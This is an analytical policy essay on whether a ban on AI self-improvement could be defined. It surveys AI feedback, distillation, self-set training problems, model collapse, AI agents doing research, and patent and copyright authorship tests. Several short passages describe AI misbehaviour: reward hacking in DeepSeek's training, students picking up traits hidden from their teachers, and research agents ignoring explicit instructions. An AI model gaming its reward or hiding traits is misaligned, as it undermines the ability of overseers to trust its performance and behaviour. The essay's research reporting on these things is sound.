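AI feedback grew out of training on human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, often tens of thousands of them, and developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the preference model scores its answers higher.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept human ratings for helpfulness but replaced human ratings of harm with a model's. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It usually gave harmful advice. They asked it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. After several rounds, each with a randomly chosen principle, they fine-tuned a pretrained model (trained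 it further) on the final answers.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a preference model on these choices and the human helpfulness ratings, then used it for reinforcement learning.

The only human input on harm was about ten principles and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human ratings of harm. Bai and colleagues describe the method as training "through self-improvement", so a literal ban on AI self-improvement would cover it.

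*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek used an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to teach its new R1 model to give helpful answers. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs that showed a clear average difference. It used this reward model for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering better.

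Chen and colleagues cite about 80 percent agreement between model judges and people. They note that the judges tend to favour longer answers and answers they generated themselves.

### Distillation

A student can learn from its teacher's probabilities or from its text. To complete "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 percent and Sydney 6 percent, and a student that matches those numbers also learns which wrong answers are plausible. A student that sees only text learns to predict the teacher's answers word by word. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns to imitate that too.

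DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller "student" models built on two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen students had 1.5 billion to 32 billion and learned from about 800,000 examples that R1 had curated. DeepSeek reported that the students outperformed small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 70-billion-parameter Llama student beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

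Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but it found that some web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

A student model can surpass its teacher when the teacher is an earlier version of itself. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. As teacher it sees extra information, such as a reference solution, and as student it learns to give similar answers without that information. Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which a model gets better at writing code by training on samples of its own output, without checking whether the code works. Nobody has established where such gains stop, and the standard method of giving the teacher extra information consistently fails on models that reason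 at length.

### Training on checked answers and self-set problems

To make synthetic mathematics examples, a developer can have a model write several solutions to each question. A program then removes malformed or duplicate solutions and compares the final answers with known ones. The model trains on the solutions that pass, and the cycle can repeat. A solution with wrong reasoning still passes if its final answer is a lucky guess.

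DeepSeek built such a step into R1's training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version generated candidate answers, and developers fine-tuned that same version on the best of them, mixed with other data.

An experimental version, R1-Zero, relied even more heavily on its own answers. DeepSeek trained it on questions with checkable answers, sampling 16 answers to each and rewarding the correct, properly formatted ones. Training used no human-written solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model learned from its own attempts, but the questions and the method of checking answers came from outside.

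Self-rewarding models also do without the outside check. The same model writes several answers, scores them, and trains to produce more like the high-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted instance of a genuinely recursive training loop, since both the answers and the scoring can improve with each round. They report that its main weakness is the model's tendency to reward the mistakes it is most confident about.

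In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model sets its own problems and an ordinary program does the checking. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the checker runs the program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output both times. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The checker runs code to verify each answer.

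The problem-setting half of the system earns a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. The reward therefore steers the model towards problems it can solve only some of the time. The researchers supplied one seed example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

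This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on outside coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

The method did worse than training on human-curated data in some comparisons. On mathematics alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1, against 45.8 for a model trained on curated mathematics problems. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model, it gained 3.2 points, fewer than the 4.5 from an existing method that used human-curated problems. The "zero data" in the project's name refers only to the self-teaching stage, because every model in the study had already been pretrained. Zhao and colleagues reported that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and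 called for training that takes safety into account.

### Model collapse

These gains seem to conflict with a well-known finding that models deteriorate when trained on other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 2,000 passages and a model writes 1,000 passages for its successor. The chance that none of them contain the fact is about 60 percent, and if none do, the successor never sees it and cannot pass it on. Over many generations, variety shrinks and errors accumulate.

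Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on real Wikipedia text cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Performance fell, and by the fifth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about translation into more than 100 languages. When they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each round, performance declined only slightly.

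*Position* (2025) replies that discussion of model collapse has reduced a complicated question to a simple threat, and that researchers use eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes several of them, including error that grows without limit, variety that shrinks to nothing, and a change in how performance improves with more data. A model could meet one definition without meeting the others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable.

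The experiment on OPT-125m also didn't filter out bad text, whereas developers usually filter synthetic data before using it, so it is weak evidence about a process like DeepSeek's. But checking answers doesn't guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on code with a reliable pass-or-fail test improved, then collapsed within the same run, with performance sometimes falling to nearly zero. They conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, that no practical system needs to run that way, and that nobody knows how little outside information is enough. Model collapse is a poor reason to consider a ban unnecessary, because developers can avoid the conditions that cause it.

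### Hidden traits

Distillation raises a different worry, because a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data, an effect called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the original experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

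The effect was stronger for politicians. A Qwen student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers. When the teacher was primed to favour Trump, that rose to about 78 percent. For pandas, one of the animals tested, a classifier could barely distinguish the primed teacher's lists from neutral ones, so reading the data would not have revealed the preference.

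Other results suggest that the effect is unreliable. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a model from a third family, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small add-ons to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one set-up, a student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test opened with the same standing instruction as its training, and in 12.9 percent without it. The original model named them in 8.9 percent.

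*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students may pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait could miss. This is a good reason to test students broadly before release, but it does not support banning distillation, especially since all of van der Weijden and colleagues' students started from the same model as their teachers, and DeepSeek's did not.

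### What a literal ban would do

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* selected studies using a definition that covers any loop in which an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience help to propose and retain changes. All three practices are hard to exclude under this definition, because synthetic data and distillation use outputs and AI feedback uses evaluations. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs would be at least as broad if a court decided that writing or grading the training data was a major role. The Beijing wording is much more lenient because people approve and assist with nearly all of this work.

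A ban on AI self-improvement, read literally, would make most current post-training illegal. Chen and colleagues describe training on a model's own data, scores or teaching signals as the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard. Developers would have to return to human-written examples and human ratings, and collect new ratings whenever they changed what they wanted from a model. They would also lose Constitutional AI, which makes models less harmful. If the ban extended to pretraining, they would have to separate human from machine text across the web. DeepSeek's experience with OpenAI's answers suggests this would be very difficult.

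A blanket exemption also has a drawback, because it would cover what is probably the clearest existing example of a model's own work producing a large improvement. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on a mathematics competition by training on its own answers, a far larger improvement than the 1 percent saving in training time that made AlphaEvolve look like ordinary engineering.

### Where a line could go

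Exempting training that uses an outside check would make training more reliable, because the check keeps errors from compounding, but it would do little to slow training down. Chen and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest as formal proofs, running code, judgments by trained models, and a model's own confidence, and they observe that self-improvement works best with the strongest checks. The exemption would therefore allow the loops that produce the largest gains and forbid the weakest. For example, it would permit Absolute Zero, in which no person writes the problems, but forbid the model's judgments of harm in Constitutional AI.

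Counting human data as the outside check would be even more permissive. Every language model in these examples was pretrained on human text, so all of them would qualify unless the rule required a minimum amount of human data in each round. Shumailov and colleagues used 10 percent in their experiment on one small model, and there is no reason to think that figure would suit others.

A rule could instead allow distillation as long as the student remains weaker than its teacher, since copying a model's abilities into a smaller one does not by itself advance the frontier. But a student may be better than its teacher at coding and worse at everything else, and a developer can only find this out after training it. Self-distillation makes the comparison harder, because the teacher is the same model shown the answer. A weaker student could also speed up research if it needed little enough compute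 that a developer could run many more copies, since Chan and colleagues' estimate of an AI workforce depends on the number of copies. The rule would not cover AI feedback, where a weaker model can judge a stronger one's answers.

A rule based on the number of training rounds addresses the worry about feedback more directly, because a gain that happens once cannot compound. It would allow DeepSeek's students, which learned from R1 in a single pass, but not a self-rewarding model that repeats its training cycle. But reinforcement learning is itself a series of rounds. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps, each using answers written by a recent version of the model. Counting only the passes between released models would permit this, but it would also permit a chain of models in which each trained on the last one's output. Whether each student in that chain is a successor model is a separate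 question.

Repeated training does not always produce compounding gains, either. Chen and colleagues describe companies that run one training campaign after another without learning how to run the next one better. Absolute Zero's repeated rounds raised the model's scores in coding and mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues designed the training method themselves and did not test whether the model had become better at designing such methods. A limit on rounds would therefore need to specify what the rounds improve. Otherwise, it would forbid reinforcement learning on problems that people chose and a program can check, which is how DeepSeek taught R1 to reason.

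## What if AI writes the training code and designs the experiments?

Human researchers designed Absolute Zero's training method. People at the leading AI companies now hand much of that kind of work to AI agents, which write training code, run experiments and sometimes choose the next experiment.

### What the person still decides

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns better if its learning rate falls gradually during training. If she uses autocompletion, she still makes every decision, including whether to keep each suggested line. If she uses a chatbot instead, she might ask it for a function that lowers the learning rate on a given schedule and paste the code into her program. She no longer chooses each line, but she still decides what the function does and where it goes.

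A coding agent can make the whole change itself, from finding and editing the right files to running the tests and fixing whatever fails. The researcher decides what the experiment is and whether to accept the finished code. If the agent can also start training runs, she can ask it to try twenty schedules, restart any run that crashes and plot the results. She still picks the schedules and the measure of success, and she interprets the plot.

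She gives up more control when she asks the agent for any schedule that beats the current one. She sets only the goal, the measure and the budget, and the agent uses each result to decide what to try next. She could hand over still more by asking why small models learn slowly, without naming a measure, or by asking what her team should study next.

Anthropic describes its own staff as partway along this path. It says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude still has large gaps in judgment in choosing goals.

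### Training code with a fixed goal

Agents do best when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Each time it releases a model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

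The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic itself warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. AlphaEvolve gained 23 percent on a kernel that Google's engineers had already tuned. The comparison between models on the same code is more informative, though it is still a company's own test of its own products.

Anthropic left more to the agents in its project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed roughly 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had already turned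 the open question into a score the agents could improve by writing the scoring rubric themselves.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment where no such number exists. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. However, these choices were easier to beat because they were already known to be poor. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

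### What the share of code counts

The figure companies publicise most is the share of their code that AI writes. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's Spanish-language report *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the code reaches production without human editing, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

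Anthropic defined its May 2026 figure more clearly, as the share of lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude. That share was more than 80 percent. Anthropic considers this conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate automatically. Its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more also counted scripts and experimental code.

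Other claims do not fit a trend. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed a 90 percent claim that press reports had attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's own figure in May was about a fifth lower, presumably because Cherny and the company were counting different things, not because people had gone back to writing more of the code.

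Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure covers all the company's new code, most of which presumably has nothing to do with training models. By October, Pichai was saying that the share no longer meant much because AI influenced nearly every line Google shipped, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google introduced its Argon coding agent, when code submissions rose 30 percent and the number of changes that engineers had to reverse fell by about a third.

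A high share of AI-written code does not even show that people write less code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as many lines by hand as before, Claude would still have written seven of every eight lines, or 88 percent. Many do write less, and one told the company they had written none for about five months. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether AI has replaced human programming or added to it. Anthropic also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

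### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still have to turn questions into well-defined tasks and direct the work.

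OpenAI's data show that the agents still needed direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition, which last a few days, and the figure excludes failed tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome.

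By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic wait for human input during about 80 percent of session time.

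OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to do, to building and running it, to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. That may well be true, but output volume is weak evidence for it. Deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the output even if agents did all of it.

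### An independent test on unpublished questions

These figures all come from companies measuring their own work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test, which it calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

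Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because they distrust the alternatives. In most tests of AI research, agents try to raise a fixed score, so the tests don't measure how well agents choose what to study. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

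One of the two questions was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and full web access to write a paper worthy of a top conference.

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. The agents' performance surprised Kirgis and colleagues. Before seeing any results, nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

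The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, an inference its reviewer called "a huge leap".

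The agents were not held back by time or money, since both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers, which included a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started again with a different approach. They also ignored some explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

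Many people feared that agents would hide or misrepresent results to make a paper look stronger, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this. When the agents' more marketable claims failed, the agents dropped them.

To check whether the model or the surrounding software was to blame, the team repeated the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and produced no novel contribution. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. His claim may be consistent with this result, because an intern usually gets a task that someone else has defined.

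The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Core members of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The team plans further tests with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. The engineering result is more secure than the research result, because an agent that repairs a GPU cluster has shown that it can, while a bad paper may be due to the set-up or the model's age.

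### Doing the work and choosing it

Anthropic's tests and the shadow evaluations agree more than their headlines suggest. Given a goal and a way to measure it, agents can match or beat skilled researchers. They are much worse at deciding what evidence would settle a question or when to abandon an approach. In the team's earlier work, the same agent software, running an older Claude model, built and shipped an iPhone app on its own.

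It is less clear how much this weakness matters for AI progress. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents already do well. On that view, people who only choose directions could still steer far more research than before. Kirgis and colleagues concede they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, so their result cannot rule this out.

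The weakness may also be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues note that a program able to judge research reliably could serve as a training signal, and that their AI reviewers did reject the bad papers. But every paper in the study was bad, so the results don't show whether those reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

### Why a ban on AI-written code would miss its target

ControlAI's rule would let AI write only trivial functions for systems that improve AI. At Anthropic, it would cover most of the more than 90 percent of contributions that Claude writes, including bug fixes and test scripts that nobody would call self-improvement. AI-written code is also common elsewhere. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Anthropic finds that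 the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. A laboratory that stopped using agents would still depend on open-source software that outsiders write with them.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to who is doing the research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the programming for their two papers but failed to answer either research question.

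The measure can mislead in the other direction too. A researcher might plan every experiment in detail and have Claude write all 10,000 lines of the code. AI's share would be 100 percent, even though she made every research decision. At another laboratory, an agent might spend a month running experiments with a 10,000-line training program that people wrote by hand. For each experiment, it changes five lines in a settings file, judges the result and chooses what to try next. After 200 experiments it has written 1,000 lines, about 9 percent of the total. A limit on the share of code written by AI would stop the researcher but not the agent.

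## Could a human authorship test borrowed from patent and copyright law work?

Patent and copyright lawyers already judge who contributed what to a work, without counting lines. In the United States only a person can be an inventor or an author, so when a machine has helped, someone must judge whether a person did enough to qualify. A ban on AI self-improvement could use the same test to allow improvements that a person invented with an AI's help while forbidding those that no person invented.

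### Who conceived the invention

Under US patent law, inventorship depends on conception, the mental part of inventing. An inventor must form "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experimentation. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. This definition comes from court decisions such as *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Labs* (1994). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) repeats it in two summaries of the case law on AI and inventors for its examiners, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) and *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced the 2024 version.

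Building an invention does not by itself make someone an inventor. But in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where nobody can be sure what they have until an experiment works, courts accept that an inventor may be able to prove conception only by pointing to the successful experiment. Machine learning is arguably just as unpredictable.

When several people worked on an invention, courts decide who counts as an inventor using three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Each person must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or building, make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole, and do more than explain well-known concepts to the real inventors. If one engineer thinks of a new way to schedule the learning rate, a second works out the formula that keeps it stable, and a third explains how existing schedules work, the third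 is not an inventor, however useful the explanation was, because failing any one factor rules a person out.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on two patent applications, and the USPTO refused them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, agreed that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court said it did not have to decide whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help. Its ruling was based on the wording of the statute, not the limits of AI, and the USPTO later acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a person did them.

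### What the patent office changed

In February 2024 the USPTO extended the *Pannu* factors to inventions that people make with AI. Even a person working alone with an AI system had to show a significant contribution to every claim, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. The agency conceded that there was no bright-line test. It published two examples, one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and the other about a cancer compound. According to WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), both showed that people who use AI can be inventors if they contribute significantly and recognise the invention.

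On 28 November 2025 the USPTO rescinded that notice in full. It reasoned that *Pannu* determines which of several people are joint inventors, and that someone who works alone with an AI system has no joint inventors because the AI is not a person. That person must now meet the ordinary conception standard, as for any other invention. Teams still apply *Pannu* among their human members. The USPTO now likens AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and says the AI systems may generate ideas but "remain tools used by the human inventor". It still rejects any application that names an AI as an inventor, and examiners still presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

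Patent lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, treated the new notice as the current rule in March 2026 and called it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) describe a change of administration, not of law, in which examiners must read the same precedents more flexibly and more in favour of granting patents. Both accounts seem right. The written standard for a lone inventor is now stricter, since she needs the complete idea, not just a significant part. But examiners no longer measure her contribution against the AI's, so an applicant who can describe her invention in detail may have an easier time.

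The withdrawn version is more useful for a ban because the USPTO wrote it for cases in which a machine did much of the inventing. Under this significant-contribution test, an improvement would count as human work only if at least one person contributed significantly to conceiving it.

### Prompts, selection and editing

Thaler also tried to register a copyright for a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine, listing the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). Writing for the court, Millett noted that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, that heirs can inherit rights in it, and that owners transfer it by signature, whereas machines have no comparable lifespan, heirs or signatures. Reading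 the statute as a whole, she concluded that a human being must author a work "in the first instance".

The harder question is how much a person must contribute to count as the author, and Millett did not decide it. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he had told the Copyright Office that it worked autonomously, and Millett held that he had waived the argument. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) notes that future cases will have to settle how much human contribution is enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, which left the ruling in place and the question open (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

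In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), the Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone do not make the user an author. It asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe, but it left out the detailed woodwork the Office had also requested and showed the newspaper in a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The same prompt then produced a very different cat. The Office reasoned that the user supplied an idea and the system determined how it was expressed. Revising the prompt repeatedly doesn't make the user an author, because each attempt is only "re-rolling" the dice and copyright does not reward effort. Choosing the best picture doesn't make the user an author either.

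A person can hold copyright in what she adds to a work made with AI. The Copyright Office has protected the arrangement of text and AI-generated images in a comic book, though not the images themselves. When an AI system rendered an artist's drawing in realistic detail, the Office registered only her drawing, which remained visible in the result. The same principle applies when people, rather than AI systems, carry out the instructions. A man who gave a printer detailed instructions for redrawing a set of maps was their author, because the printer's work was mechanical. But a court held that supplying the idea for a computer program did not make a customer its author.

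Other countries set different tests for authorship. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated image, citing the more than 150 prompts he had chosen and his later adjustments. Japan's guidelines count the number of attempts as one factor. In Britain, if a computer generates a work without a human author, the law gives authorship to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. The British test would be useless in a ban on AI self-improvement, because someone always arranges for the AI to run, so all of its research would count as human-authored.

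### Forty learning-rate schedules

Suppose a researcher trains small language models with a learning rate that halves at fixed intervals, and she asks an agent for a better schedule. The agent devises forty, trains a model with each, and returns a table of the final errors. She picks the one with the lowest error, and her team uses it to train the next model. Assume the schedule is new.

Under the 2024 patent guidance, she is not an inventor. Her request posed a problem, which is not conception. Recognising that an AI's output is good does not necessarily make someone an inventor either, particularly when its merits are apparent, as they are from a table of errors. A person who runs a successful experiment on the output may qualify, but here the agent ran the experiments. The USPTO also said that merely owning or overseeing an AI system is not enough.

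The 2025 guidance makes the answer less certain. When she typed her request, she had only a general goal. After reading the table, she can describe the schedule exactly, and an inventor proves conception by describing the invention. The USPTO cites an old ruling about the telegraph inventor Samuel Morse, in which the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor drew on books or on conversations with experts. But Morse used what he learned to reach his own solution, and she received hers complete, so she probably fails this test too.

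Copyright would not protect the schedule itself, because the law excludes ideas, procedures and methods. It could protect the code that implements the schedule, but the agent wrote that code, and choosing one of forty outputs does not make a person its author.

The verdict would change if she had told the agent to lower the learning rate whenever successive updates pulled the weights in opposite directions, and left it to try forty sizes of reduction, because she would then have conceived the method that the agent tuned. If she had also found that the agent's best schedule lowered the rate too early in long runs, and worked out a correction, that would probably count as a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance.

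Suppose instead that she chose the schedule with the fourth-lowest error rather than the lowest, because she expected it to hold up better on a large model. Researchers still supply this kind of judgment, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents often lacked. The Copyright Office would give her no credit for it. Under the 2024 guidance she would have a slightly better case, since the merits of her choice were not apparent from the table.

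The tests also separate practices that are about equally harmless. A researcher who lists forty learning rates for a grid search can claim conception, because she had every candidate in mind and the runs only showed which worked. Her claim is weaker if she uses a random search, because the program draws the values. Neither program gets better at searching, so there is no reason for a ban on AI self-improvement to treat them differently.

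### Contribution measured by quality

An authorship test does avoid the mistake of relying on a line count. The researcher who plans every experiment and leaves the code to Claude would pass easily, and the laboratory whose agent chooses 200 experiments by itself would fail. This follows from the *Pannu* factors, under which a court weighs the quality of a contribution against the full invention and ignores its volume.

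Such a test would also close some loopholes in the proposed bans. An engineer who types a goal and returns a month later has supplied "human input" without conceiving anything. The Beijing signatories set no minimum for "assistance", and requiring a significant contribution to conception would provide one. This standard would be demanding, and Anthropic's project on weak supervisors might not meet it, because the problem and scoring rubric that people supplied are closer to a research plan than to a particular solution.

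There is evidence that institutions can run tests of this kind. Courts have applied the *Pannu* factors since 1998, and by January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material, with each registration covering only the human part. A human authorship test depends on how a person used the system, not on the system's inherent characteristics, so a ban based on such a test would not have to prohibit a system just because it could do research alone.

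### Ownership and speed

Patent and copyright officials ask about human contribution to decide who owns a result. The USPTO explained in 2024 that patents exist to reward human ingenuity. If no person conceived the schedule the researcher picked, nobody can patent it, but her laboratory may still use it. Under a ban, the same finding would make the schedule illegal to use.

Courts can decide ownership without a bright line because they usually rule after the fact and the loser forfeits exclusive rights. The Sanders-Casar bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison, so an engineer would want to know before starting a run whether it was legal. The USPTO describes the inventorship inquiry as "highly fact intensive", and a test like that would give her little assurance.

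An authorship test also doesn't measure the size or pace of improvement. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule would fail the test because the system wrote it, although the rule saved only 1 percent of Gemini's training time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would pass because people designed its training method, although its gain was far larger. That single human idea covered thousands of steps in which the model learned from its own answers.

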